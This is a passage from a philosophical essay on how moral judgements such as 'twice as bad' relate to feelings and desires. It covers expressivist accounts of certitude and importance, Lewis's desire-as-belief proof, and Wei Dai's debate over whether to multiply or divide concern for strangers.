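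MacAskill and colleagues describe Mark Schroeder's solution, which gives the attitude more structure. To think that murder is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for murder, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. These two attitudes conflict because their contents conflict. Someone who has no opinion about whether murder is wrong is for neither.

### Certainty, importance and stability

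Michael Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, argued that desires also have too little structure to represent how moral judgements vary. Judgements vary in how confident a person is in them (certitude), how much weight they give something (importance), and how stable the person's confidence is when they learn new information (robustness). The agent might be 95% confident that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000, then only 60% confident after reading Taurek. Its confidence would have fallen, but the ratio it was considering would still be 2, not 1.3.

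A desire has a strength, which can be more or less stable. If stability represents robustness, strength must represent both certitude and importance, which can vary independently. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who doubts that an autonomous life has great value but is sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value.

Desires about desires would supply two strengths instead of one. How strongly the agent wants to have a desire could represent the judgement's certitude, and the strength of the desire it wants to have could represent importance. Smith objected that this assignment is arbitrary, since the two could just as well be reversed. It would also make confidence always outweigh importance, because a desire that someone only wants to have does not move them. Yet a slight suspicion that something matters enormously can outweigh a firm conviction that something else matters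 a little.

Lenman (2003) answered Smith in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* by combining the attitude with an ordinary belief. On one of the accounts he offers, to judge that I ought to keep my promises is to want to keep them because I believe that an improved version of me, perhaps clever and fully informed, would want me to. Importance is how strongly the improved self would want this, and certitude is how confident I am that it would. The strength of my own desire separately shows how much I care about doing what I judge best.

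On Lenman's account, the agent's two numbers that seemed to clash are about different things. "Twice as bad" is about how averse its improved self would be to 2,000 deaths compared with 1,000, while the 23% is about how the agent feels now. If the agent is less concerned than it thinks its improved self would want it to be, Lenman would call that weakness of will, which does not make the judgement insincere.

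Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, gave a similar answer. The speaker's own attitudes determine what kind of advisor to listen to, and how good the speaker judges something to be depends on how much they think that advisor would approve of it. The advisor need not be well informed. Ridge borrows Richard Holton's example of the Muggletonians, a religious sect who thought that reason and knowledge were harmful, and who would have seen fully informed versions of themselves as something like Satan. Both accounts resemble Hume's explanation of equal blame, because both involve a belief about what someone would feel from a better position. They remain expressivist because treating that position as better is an attitude and not a belief.

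Bykvist and Olson (2009) criticised both replies in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude*. The main problem with Lenman's account, as MacAskill and colleagues present it, is that it covers only doubt about a psychological question, namely what the improved self would want. The agent might be certain that a clever, fully informed version of itself would be twice as averse to 2,000 deaths, and still wonder whether those deaths are twice as bad. Ridge replied in 2003 that it is unclear whether people can have degrees of confidence in their most basic conception of the good. But an agent who becomes less confident in adding up deaths after reading Taurek seems to have just this kind of doubt.

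Ridge later suggested that moral certainty also depends on how strongly a person wants to follow the advisor, compared with their other desires. Bykvist and Olson objected that falling in love would then make people less certain about morality, since it strengthens their other desires. If certainty depended on the absolute strength of the desire instead, depression would eliminate it, although depressed people can be as sure as ever that cruelty is wrong.

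Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, used Schroeder's attitude of being for something to distinguish certitude from importance. In his account, certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how much blame they are for. Someone can be strongly for mild blame of tax evaders, or weakly for severe blame of people who eat factory-farmed chicken. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, replied that listlessness would still reduce moral certainty on this account. They also pointed out that certainty has a maximum but desire does not, because we can always imagine wanting something more.

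*Attitudinal Ambivalence* defends expressivism, holding that moral doubt consists of mixed attitudes rather than uncertain belief. According to *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, critics have criticised all the earlier solutions, and Ridge has since proposed that expressivists can say exactly what their opponents say about certitude.

Most of this trouble concerns confidence, whereas "twice as bad" concerns importance, so the agent could use Lenman's account of importance even if his account of doubt fails. Importance does not need a maximum for one thing to be twice as important as another, just as one rope can be twice as long as another although there is no maximum length. But a ratio does require a zero point, which indifference might provide, and a way of comparing amounts. Saying that an improved self would be twice as averse to the larger disaster does not explain what being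 twice as averse consists in.

The blog post *Affect, Drive and Evaluation* (2007) distinguishes three things that philosophers may confuse when they talk about desire: pleasant feeling, motivation to act, and how much someone endorses something on reflection. Each suggests a different account of what a person expresses by saying "twice as bad".

### Twice the feeling

If "twice as bad" expresses a feeling that is twice as strong, the agent is using the wrong words. Based on its distress, it should say that about 10,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000. If it knows how its distress changes with the number of deaths, its usual statement is insincere. If it has never compared its reactions, it is sincere but mistaken about its own feelings. It is not inconsistent in either case, because it has only one attitude, which it misdescribes.

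Ewing (1948) made a related point about pleasure in *Utilitarianism*. Some philosophers, including Hume and Moritz Schlick, had defined "good" as what people feel approval for, and then used what people approve of to argue that only pleasure is good. Ewing replied that even if people approve only of things that bring pleasure to someone, their approval is not proportionate to the *amount* of pleasure. In one of his examples, he is the only person in Cambridge who has any pleasure, but he has 70,000 times as much as the average resident now enjoys. The total pleasure would be about the same as it is now, but few people would approve of both situations equally. He concluded that the definition would not support hedonism, the view that things are good in proportion to their pleasantness.

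The same reasoning applies to deaths. If the badness of an event were defined by how much distress people felt about it, then 2,000 deaths would be only 23% worse than 1,000 for anyone like the agent, and the agent would have to give up its judgement. But Ewing rejected that definition as well as hedonism, so his argument shows what would follow from tying value to feeling and gives no reason to tie them. The cases also differ, because people who prefer the real Cambridge can defend their preference by saying that its pleasures are more fairly shared, whereas the agent has no defence of its 23% and does not want one.

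An expressivist can resist Ewing's inference too. Ewing was criticising a definition on which facts about approval determine what is good. Expressivists deny that the agent's sentence is about the agent's feelings, so measuring those feelings cannot prove it wrong. They still have to explain how the sentence can be sincere, and the strength of the agent's feeling does not explain that.

### A pattern of choice

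The agent might instead be expressing a disposition to choose in a certain way, such as indifference between N deaths for certain and a 50% chance of 2N. More generally, suppose that it weights outcomes by their probability, and that it is indifferent when the chance of 2N deaths is $p$. If $B$ is the badness shown in its choices, then

$$p\,B(2N) = B(N), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{B(2N)}{B(N)} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

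Indifference at 50% gives a ratio of two. An agent that based its choices on its distress would be indifferent at 81%, which gives a ratio of 1.23.

This account suits Gibbard's theory particularly well. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that plans can represent importance, because it is unclear that one plan can be stronger than another. But a set of plans can represent a ratio even if no plan has a strength. The agent could plan to accept 1,000 certain deaths rather than a more than 50% chance of 2,000, and to take the gamble if the chance is lower. Together, these plans represent 2,000 deaths as exactly twice as bad as 1,000.

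If the agent follows such plans, it is sincere and its words are accurate, however little it feels. If it would instead choose according to its distress, it is either insincere or mistaken about how it would choose. It could also make the plans calmly and then take a 60% chance of 2,000 deaths to avoid 1,000 certain ones. It would then be inconsistent, because its choice would contradict its plan. This seems to describe at least some of the people in Vienna who endorsed giving aid in proportion to need and then chose to save fewer lives. If their judgement had been only the choice they went on to make, that choice could not have contradicted it.

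The trouble with this account is that the judgement and the pattern can occur separately. Someone who agrees that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000 might still choose 1,000 certain deaths over a 50% chance of 2,000, because they think it especially important to avoid the worst possible outcome. An official might be indifferent between the two options only because a government manual requires officials to compare expected deaths. The official could follow the manual perfectly for an entire career while thinking it mistaken.

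### A norm that calls for twice the feeling

A norm can apply to people who do not comply with it. On the model of Gibbard's earlier theory, the agent could be expressing its acceptance of a norm that calls for twice as much distress at 2,000 deaths as at 1,000. Its judgement would be sincere if it really accepted this norm. The agent would not be mistaken about its feelings, because accepting a norm does not involve claiming to satisfy it. Nor would it be inconsistent, any more than someone who thinks they should forgive an old rival but has not managed to.

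But the agent may not accept this norm once it sees what the norm requires. A million deaths now cause it 63 units of distress, and 1,000 deaths cause 7.9. To make its distress at a million deaths 1,000 times its distress at 1,000 deaths, it could raise the first to about 7,900 units, which would probably leave it unable to help anyone. It could instead reduce the second to 0.06 of a unit, about a sixteenth of what it now feels about a single death. The agent could reasonably refuse both changes and still judge that a million deaths are 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 deaths.

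Bykvist and Olson use a similar case against Sepielli. A utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong and yet oppose blaming murderers, because blame reduces overall happiness. A defender of the norm could answer that great distress is *fitting* even when it does no good. The fact that distress does no good would then be the wrong kind of reason to reject the norm. But Bykvist and Olson note that philosophers have no generally accepted way to separate the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. An expressivist would also have to explain which attitude "fitting" expresses.

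The agent could avoid these problems by accepting a norm for its decisions, not its feelings, that gives 2,000 deaths twice the weight of 1,000. Accepting this norm does not require unbearable distress, and people can accept it but fail to follow it. This also explains the case of the official, who follows the norm without accepting it. The agent would still be sincere in accepting the norm if distress sometimes determined its choices. It would be inconsistent only if it also accepted a norm that allowed distress to determine them.

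This seems the best of the expressivist accounts, but accepting a norm takes more than announcing it. Lenman thinks that people have not made a judgement unless they care at least a little about acting on it. An agent that accepts the norm will tend to reconsider a decision when it notices that it decided out of distress, and to criticise other people for the same mistake. If it never does anything like this, it has corrected what it says without accepting the norm.

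## Lewis's proof about desires and beliefs about the good

An agent that accepts a norm for its decisions might hope that its valuations will always agree with its judgements. David Lewis, who thought that valuing something is desiring to desire it, tried to prove that one precise version of this hope cannot be fulfilled. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) defended Hume's view that only desires move us to act, and opposed the view that rational people desire things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. He gave a simpler proof in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996.

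The result also matters to expressivists, some of whom hold that believing something is good is just valuing it in a certain way. Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that this view seems to commit them to the same match between desire and belief.

### Desirability and the probability of being good

Lewis used a measure of desirability from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. It applies to propositions, such as "the government will build a flood barrier". To find out how desirable a proposition A is, a person lists the different ways $S_1, S_2, \dots$ in which A could come true, and takes an average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each would be if A were true:

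$$V(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,V(A\wedge S_i).$$

Suppose a barrier that works has a desirability of 1, one that fails has a desirability of 0, and any barrier has a 70% chance of working. Building a barrier then has a desirability of 0.7.

Let G be the proposition that A is good. The thesis that Lewis attacked is that, for every rational person and every proposition A,

$$V(A)=P(G).$$

Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so desirability must do so here too. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, treat the thesis as a requirement of rationality rather than a description of ordinary people, who sometimes want things they think are bad. An agent whose valuation and judgement disagreed would therefore not refute the thesis, so Lewis needed to show that even a perfectly rational agent could not always satisfy it.

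### The proof

The simpler version has four steps.

1. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This assumption is called *invariance*. Jeffrey's formula already uses the probabilities that would hold if A were true, so learning A leaves them unchanged.
2. By the thesis, the desirability of A equals $P(G)$ before the person learns A and $P(G\mid A)$ afterwards.
3. These must therefore be equal: $P(G\mid A)=P(G)$. In other words, A and G are independent, so learning A gives the person no evidence about whether A is good.
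4. The thesis applies to every rational state of mind, so A and G must remain independent whatever else the person learns. But some evidence makes them dependent.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will build the barrier (A) and a 50% chance that building it is good (G), and treats the two as independent. A well-informed friend then says that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out only the case in which both are false.

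| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, but not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and not good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that building it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that building it is good, given that it is built | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the remark, the thesis requires the barrier to have a desirability of 2/3. If the agent then learns that the government will build it, the probability that building it is good falls to 1/2, because the news alone explains why the friend's remark was true. The thesis now requires a desirability of 1/2. But by the first step, learning that the government will build the barrier cannot make it less desirable.

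The same problem arises whenever all four cases start with some probability. Williams thinks the thesis has already failed if it holds only when someone has completely ruled out one of these cases.

Requiring only that desirability be close to the probability of being good, or proportional to it, would not help much either. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that evidence can drive the two sides of the equation far apart in either direction. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the barrier is good, still thinks there is a 50% chance that it is built, and learns that A and G are *not* both true. The probability that the barrier is good falls only to about 82%, but the probability that it is good given that it is built falls to zero.

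If the proof succeeds, a thing's desirability cannot remain equal to the probability that it is good through every rational change of belief. The two can still be equal at a particular moment. Before the friend's remark, the agent could rationally give the barrier a desirability of 1/2 and a 1/2 probability of being good. Williams suggests that the worry for someone who wants to harmonise desire and judgement is that a small piece of information could destroy the harmony.

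Piller (2000) suspects in *Doing What Is Best* that the argument proves too much. Nothing in it depends on what "good" means, so it would apply equally to egoists, who think they should want whatever is good for themselves. It would even apply to people who count an option as best when it has the highest expected utility by their own estimation. Piller argues that any plausible theory of rationality has to let people want what they correctly judge to be best, so Lewis must have made a technical mistake. This is a good reason to look for a mistake, but it does not show which step is wrong.

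### Judging whether something would be good if it happened

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, offered a version of the thesis that avoids the problem. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, explains, Price's version equates the desirability of A with the probability that A is good *given that A is true*:

$$V(A)=P(G\mid A).$$

In the example, both sides equal 1/2 before the friend's remark, after it, and once the agent learns that the government will build the barrier.

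This version also gives a sensible answer when A is evidence about whether A is good. Suppose careful engineers will decide whether to build the barrier. The agent is 50% confident that building it is good, but would be 90% confident if it heard that the engineers had decided to build it. It should then welcome that news to degree 0.9, not 0.5.

Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to a different thesis, Desire by Necessity, on which the desirability of A is the probability that something objectively good happens, given A. On this thesis, rational people with the same initial probabilities and the same evidence must all want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute it, but thought it was the wrong kind of opposition to Hume. Campbell answers that each person could have their own standard of a good state of affairs, so a conditional link between desire and belief need not make everyone's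 desires alike. The agent only wants to know whether its own valuations can match its own judgements, so it could accept Price's version even if Lewis were right about what that version implies for other people.

Campbell also argues that the original proof begs the question. If the thesis is true, the probability that A is good must already be a conditional probability, that of a good state of affairs given A, so Lewis was wrong to treat A and G as logically independent propositions. But this defence requires a proposition whose probability always equals a conditional probability, and Lewis had argued elsewhere that there can be no such proposition in general. Campbell replies that those results are controversial.

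### Desire for what is already certain

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the first step, invariance. Jeffrey's measure usually gives a desirability of zero to a proposition that is certain to be true, because learning it would be no news. The desirability of a good outcome therefore falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more probable. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that someone who is almost certain to survive the day would not be very excited to hear that they will, but would be devastated to hear that they won't. Similarly, people will pay to bring about something they want, but not if they know it will happen anyway.

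However, invariance is not just an oversight by Lewis, since according to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, both Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accepted a thesis that implies it. Invariance follows from Jeffrey's formula if the value of each fully described outcome stays fixed when a person learns something, but fails if the person resets the zero point to match what they now expect. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that this resetting need not change the order in which someone ranks possible worlds.

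The fixed scale suits the agent's question better, because the agent wants to know how bad 2,000 deaths are, and a flood is just as bad after everyone knows it has happened. Rejecting invariance may save the thesis for desires understood as responses to news, but those are not quite the valuations the agent wants to match to its judgement.

Causal decision theory also avoids the first step, because it evaluates an action by what it would bring about and not by what it would be evidence for. A person can find it probable that *if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did*, while doubting that *if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have*. Causal theories use the probabilities of conditionals of the second kind, and learning A can change these, so the original proof fails. But Williams shows that similar proofs succeed on some popular formulations of causal decision theory,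 including one for people who know the objective chances. One formulation avoids these proofs, but Williams thinks it is objectionable on other grounds.

### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both invariance and the thesis by restricting what each applies to. They describe a possible world as a pair consisting of a factual state, which includes all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good. They set the probability of each pair to the probability of its factual state multiplied by the probability of its evaluative state. So if A is purely factual and G is purely evaluative, learning A cannot change the probability of G, and the two remain independent however many facts the person learns.

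The friend's remark falls outside this restriction because "A or G" mixes a fact with a value. Bradley and List are not surprised that, once someone learns such a mixture, their evaluation of A may depend on whether A is true. They agree with Lewis that three claims cannot all be true: that desire always matches belief about desirability, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A and its desirability are sometimes correlated. But they see no reason to accept all three. A follower of Hume can reject the first, and others can reject the second or the third.

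Williams also doubts that every proposition could be the only thing someone learns at a given moment. This doubt is less persuasive in the barrier example, since a person could presumably learn from a trusted friend only that at least one of the two claims was true. Defenders of the restricted thesis need not deny this, because they can say that their thesis covers only factual learning.

The agent's linear judgement fits the restriction unusually well. News that a flood killed 2,000 people is evidence about the flood, but not about whether 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000. The judgement that building a barrier is good fits less well, because it depends partly on facts such as whether the barrier will work. Bradley and List consider the thesis least objectionable when A is a complete description of the facts, which leaves no uncertainty about them.

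### Letting the meaning of "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps the proposition G fixed while the agent's beliefs change. On some theories, the sentence "A is good" expresses different propositions for people in different states of mind, much as "I am hungry" does for different speakers. The friend's remark leaves the desirability of the barrier at 1/2, because it doesn't change any probabilities conditional on the government building the barrier. The original proposition G now has probability 2/3, but "building it is good" may now express a different proposition, whose probability is 1/2.

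Lewis anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". We can find a proposition whose probability matches almost any strength of desire, but that gives us no reason to think the proposition is about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics give a reason for the shift. If "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A, its content depends on the speaker's attitudes. If the right action is the one with the highest expected goodness given the agent's beliefs, which action is right changes with those beliefs.

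The first of these theories, though, makes moral disagreement hard to explain. When the agent says that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000 and a follower of Taurek denies it, both could be truthfully reporting their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can take such a difference as a sign that someone's attitudes formed badly, so they still have something to discuss. This reply is more convincing for "right", because people who disagree about what an action will achieve can exchange evidence. It is less useful to an agent that wants to correct its valuation, because the agent can't correct its desires using a judgement that shifts to fit them.

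### Degrees of goodness

Even without Lewis's proof, the simple thesis would be useless for comparing numbers of deaths, because it leaves out Michael Smith's distinction between certitude and importance.

Bradley and Stefánsson give a counterexample that depends on this distinction. Two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown without help. Saving Ann would almost certainly be good, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone. The simple thesis then implies that the probability that saving both is good is nearly 2, which is impossible. We could avoid this by lowering the first probability, but then we would have to be less than 50% confident that saving Ann is good. With six friends in the water, our confidence that saving any one of them is good could be no higher than 1/6.

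The thesis would make an agent extremely insensitive to numbers. If the agent is 95% sure that preventing 1,000 deaths is good and 99% sure that preventing 2,000 is good, it should want the second only about 4% more than the first, whereas its distress is more sensitive to numbers than that.

The remedy is to replace the probability that something is good with its *expected* goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that followers and opponents of Hume alike should accept that a rational person desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness. If $G_i$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$, this means that

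$$V(A)=\sum_i i\,P(G_i\mid A).$$

Suppose that saving nobody has a goodness of 0 and saving 1,000 people has a goodness of 1. The agent is 80% confident that saving 2,000 has a goodness of 2, and 20% confident that saving the second thousand adds nothing. The expected goodness of saving 2,000 is then $0.8\times2+0.2\times1=1.8$, so the agent should want it 1.8 times as much as saving 1,000. To justify a ratio of only 1.23, the agent would have to be 77% confident that the second thousand lives add nothing. An agent that is confident in its linear judgement therefore cannot explain such a low ratio as moral uncertainty.

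Degrees of goodness alone do not defeat Lewis's argument. He considered a version of the thesis in which desirability equals the expected goodness of A itself, without the condition that A is true, and attacked it in much the same way. Broome's version avoids that attack because, like Price's, it uses probabilities given A. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's version follows from Jeffrey's formula if each world's degree of goodness equals its desirability. Since they reject invariance, they must add that the worlds counted as "good to degree $i$" change as the person learns. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* offers a proof that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, which may be a further problem.

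### Wanting without warmth

Desires in Lewis's sense do not have to be felt. In one of his examples, your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, who is affable and an old friend of yours, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane. Lewis calls your desire to have Neiss as a colleague "warm", because you take pleasure in the prospect. He calls your desire to hire the best candidate "cold", but it too can move you to act.

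The agent could therefore satisfy Broome's thesis by giving 2,000 deaths the right weight in its choices, even if it felt only 23% more distress about them than about 1,000. Jeffrey's formula doesn't describe that distress, because it gives a proposition the same desirability however someone describes it, while the agent's distress at 2,000 deaths depends on whether it thinks of them as one disaster or two. Neither Lewis's proof nor the replies to it settle whether the distress should follow the agent's judgement.

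## Choosing whether the feeling or the judgement gives way

If the agent's distress and its judgement are separate states and conflict, the agent could change either one or leave both alone. Yudkowsky and Soares both conclude that people should give large numbers more weight. The computer engineer Wei Dai has questioned this conclusion by comparing scope insensitivity with boredom and by pointing out that people could also become consistent by caring less about individuals.

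### Films and lives

In 2009, Dai asked how much people would pay to see a typical film once or 100 times, and to save one stranger or 100. In both cases, a typical person would pay far less than 100 times as much for the larger number. Yet Yudkowsky, who argues that the value of lives adds up, considers our weak response to many lives a mistake and our boredom with repeated pleasures a valuable trait that evolution gave us.

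Yudkowsky has described the mistake as one of arithmetic, as if the brain tried to multiply by eight and failed. Dai doubts this, since people can multiply by eight in other contexts and their concern stops growing in proportion at numbers as low as two. He thinks scope insensitivity is more likely to be an adaptation, like boredom. The flood experiment partly supports this, because spending barely rose when the number of people went from one to five, and five is easy to grasp. But an adaptation can still lead to bad choices, so we can't tell from its origin whether to correct it.

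Dai's comparison is most useful as a test of arguments for valuing lives linearly and independently of our feelings about them. Such an argument fails if it also implies that the hundredth viewing of a film is as good as the first. One argument that fails this test is that strangers' lives must be valuable because we feel good when we imagine saving a stranger. We also feel good when we watch a well-made film, but we don't conclude that watching it has value apart from the pleasure.

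The argument that each death is equally bad for its victim passes the test, because the victims are different people. Saving 100 strangers is comparable to showing a film to 100 different people, and the last showing could be as good as the first. Even saving the same stranger 100 times would differ from watching a film 100 times, since the last rescue would matter as much to the stranger as the first. So boredom gives the agent no reason to doubt its judgement.

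### Multiplying or dividing

Dai's second argument, from 2010, is harder to answer. Many of the people he talked to online were following the case of Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, and Dai wondered why he felt so little interest in a possible injustice. He realised he had noticed the same inconsistency as Yudkowsky and corrected it in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky used the slogan "shut up and multiply" to tell people to multiply their concern for one person by the number of people affected. Dai had started from his limited concern for humanity as a whole and decided that it made no sense to care much about a random individual.

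Dai (2022), in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, put the argument to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He kept the argument's original title, "Shut Up and Divide?".

Suppose someone has 10 units of concern for one stranger in danger and 30 for a million strangers. To make the two consistent, they could multiply their concern for the one by a million, giving 10 million units for the million, or divide their concern for the million by a million, giving 0.00003 units for the one. Any value per stranger between 0.00003 and 10 units would be just as consistent. The compromise in the table changes both original responses by the same factor, about 577. The last column compares strangers' lives with a holiday that the person values at 5 units.

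| Policy | Concern for one stranger | Concern for a million | Lives needed to outweigh the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Multiply | 10 | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| Divide | 0.00003 | 30 | 166,667 |
| Compromise | 0.017 | 17,321 | 289 |

The three revised policies are all linear, so they give the same result for every choice between death tolls, including gambles. They differ only when lives compete with something else, such as a holiday, money or a friend. The agent's judgement that 2N deaths are twice as bad as N therefore determines what shape its valuation should have, but not how steep the line should be.

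Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) make a similar point about donors who give more to one identified person than to people described by statistics. Since there is no correct amount to give, we can say that these donors are inconsistent, but not whether they give too much to the one or too little to the others.

Their first experiment suggests that people who learn about this inconsistency tend to resolve it by giving less to the individual. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some people saw a picture and description of a little girl, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa. On average they gave $2.83 for the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. People who had first read a short lesson about the inconsistency gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response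 to the statistics. The lesson had no detectable effect on how upset or sympathetic people said they felt, so it seems to have changed their choices more than their feelings.

The lesson said that people react "more strongly" to individuals, which some participants might have taken to mean *too* strongly. A second experiment, which also tried describing the reaction to statistics as weaker, ruled out this explanation. The failed replication that FORRT lists is a more serious reason for doubt. Maier and others (2024) found no support for the original difference between identified and statistical victims. If that difference is unreliable, so is the evidence about how people correct it. Even a reliable result would not show that dividing is the right correction.

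### Which response deserves more trust

One reader replied to Dai that people should trust their concern for small numbers of people because it evolved when they could affect only small numbers. A tribe had at most a few hundred members, and the reader thought concern stops growing linearly at about that number. The reader concluded that we should scale up our concern for one person to match the much larger numbers we can affect now.

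The flood experiment counts against the claim about a few hundred. Another reader, Daniel Kirmani, objected that the argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, he argued, people should have as many children as possible because sexual desire evolved before condoms, drink as much corn syrup as they can because a taste for sweetness evolved before industrial farming, and extend their hostility towards outsiders because it evolved before global trade.

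The first reader replied that the argument covers only conflicts between small-scale and large-scale intuitions, and that these examples mostly involve new information. This reply answers the corn syrup example better than the hostility one. Our ancestors could affect neighbouring tribes as well as their own, and Dai pointed out that they evolved to care much less about other tribes, which led to raids and warfare. If we extend the compassion they felt within the tribe, we need a reason not to extend their contempt for everyone else. We cannot appeal to the fact that compassion evolved in small groups, because contempt evolved in them too.

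The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a different reason for trusting the stronger response. As we get to know someone, we usually care more about them and see more reasons to wish them well. Those reasons, such as the person's humour or courage, do not seem to depend on our having met them. So the best explanation of our indifference to strangers is that we can't clearly see the reasons to care about them. On this view, our strong concern for a friend is a response to real reasons, and our concern for a million strangers is weak largely because of ignorance. In *Overriding Virtue* (2019), Chappell also holds that reasons of beneficence favour saving many distant people over a few nearby ones, other things being equal.

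Levelling up would require more than Dai's multiplication. If someone has 1,000 units of concern for a close friend and 10 for a stranger, levelling up raises their concern for each stranger to 1,000 units, and for a million strangers to a billion in total.

Dai replied that emotions do not work this way. Fathers care more about their own children, even ones they have never seen, than about other people's, and many couples care less about each other over the years, even as they get to know each other better. Most of the variation in Dai's own concern seemed to depend on relationships such as kinship or past help, which he could explain by their survival advantages. Chappell answered that other tendencies can override a general one, and that his argument does not require us to feel equally strongly about everyone. He was generalising from reasons we already recognise, much as Thomas Nagel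 argued that the reason to relieve our own pain is also a reason to relieve anyone else's.

Their intuitions differed, however. Dai imagined an acquaintance drowning in one pond and a stranger in another, slightly closer pond, and asked how many of the people they knew they would instinctively save before the stranger. Chappell said perhaps 90 to 99%, and was baffled that Dai thought familiarity had such a weak effect. Chappell's explanation of indifference is therefore less secure than his claim about reasons. Kinship may give a father reason to love a child he has never met, and a stranger may have every quality that makes a friend worth caring about. But someone who thinks that friendship itself creates the reasons to care will not accept that they extend to strangers.

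### What people would choose to feel

Another reply to Dai appeals to desires about desires. The writer often does not want to help strangers, but "wants to want to", and notices no wish to care less. If valuing is desiring to desire, as Lewis holds, then the writer values strangers' welfare. The writer also admits to having argued unfairly for effective altruism by asking people to generalise their occasional wish to help strangers but never their more common lack of interest.

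This reason works only for people who have the higher-order desire, and not everyone does. Someone worn out by bad news may want to care less. The desire to care more can also come from other people, since those who would benefit from our generosity have an interest in making us feel guilty. Even people who want to care more may not want to care 333,333 times as much about a million people, the increase that multiplication requires in the example. A moderate increase would satisfy many people's higher-order desires and still leave their concern far from linear.

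One of Dai's critics appealed instead to a shared ideal, arguing that caring about strangers is a more important virtue than consistency and that hardly anyone imagines a perfect society full of people who divide. Dai answered that wanting to live among altruists does not give a person a reason to become one alone. He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. He also said that as an altruist he cared about people's welfare, not about how altruistic they were.

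To test what people want for themselves, Dai imagined offering 100 random people a machine that edits emotions. They could choose to care much more about humanity in aggregate than about their friends, their family and themselves, to care much less about strangers they meet, or to stay the same. Dai doubted that most would choose the first option. The critic predicted that most would stay the same, because brain modification is frightening, and that almost nobody would choose to care less. But the critic thought many would accept a milder change that made them care much more about strangers.

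Nobody has run this experiment. If the critic's predictions are right, people's wishes favour caring more, but not full multiplication. People might also refuse the change because of what they themselves would lose. Parents might reject the first option because they love their children, while agreeing that a million deaths are a million times as bad as one.

### Whether to rely on intuitions at all

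All of these arguments rely on some intuition about whom to care for. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argues that many such intuitions have no authority. His main example is the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered close, personal violence of this kind. The minority who approved of it took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an initial reaction. Singer suggests that we inherited this reaction from ancestors who could only hurt each other at close range. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

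The same reasoning casts doubt on both numbers in Dai's puzzle. Our ancestors often saw one person suffering but never heard about a million, so evolution may explain why we respond strongly to one person's suffering and weakly to a million people's. If so, neither response shows how much we ought to care. Singer thinks the judgement that five deaths are worse than one may be a rational intuition, in which case this doubt would not apply to it. He compares it with Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's.

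Sidgwick's axiom also bears on the choice between multiplying and dividing, because it covers the person choosing. Suppose the person in the example divides their concern for everything, including the holiday, by 333,333. The holiday is then worth 0.000015 units and one stranger's life 0.00003, so they make the same choices as someone who multiplied. Dividing leads to different choices only if they exempt their own interests, and perhaps those of people close to them. Dai could agree that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but still ask why his own concern should follow that point of view.

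Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, objects that Singer relies on intuition as much as his opponents do, and merely gives his own intuitions a grander name. Lenman also doubts that evolution discredits only the intuitions Singer dislikes. A general concern for other people may have evolved too, because it improved a person's reputation, or because there were too few outsiders to make selective concern worth the trouble. An evolutionary explanation also does not always discredit an attitude. Most people still enjoy sex, and think it has a place in a good life, after they learn why humans evolved to like it. Some explanations do discredit a reaction, though. Someone who feels uneasy on hearing that a man "often" gives to charity should dismiss the feeling if they learn that a hypnotist trained them to feel disgust at the word "often".

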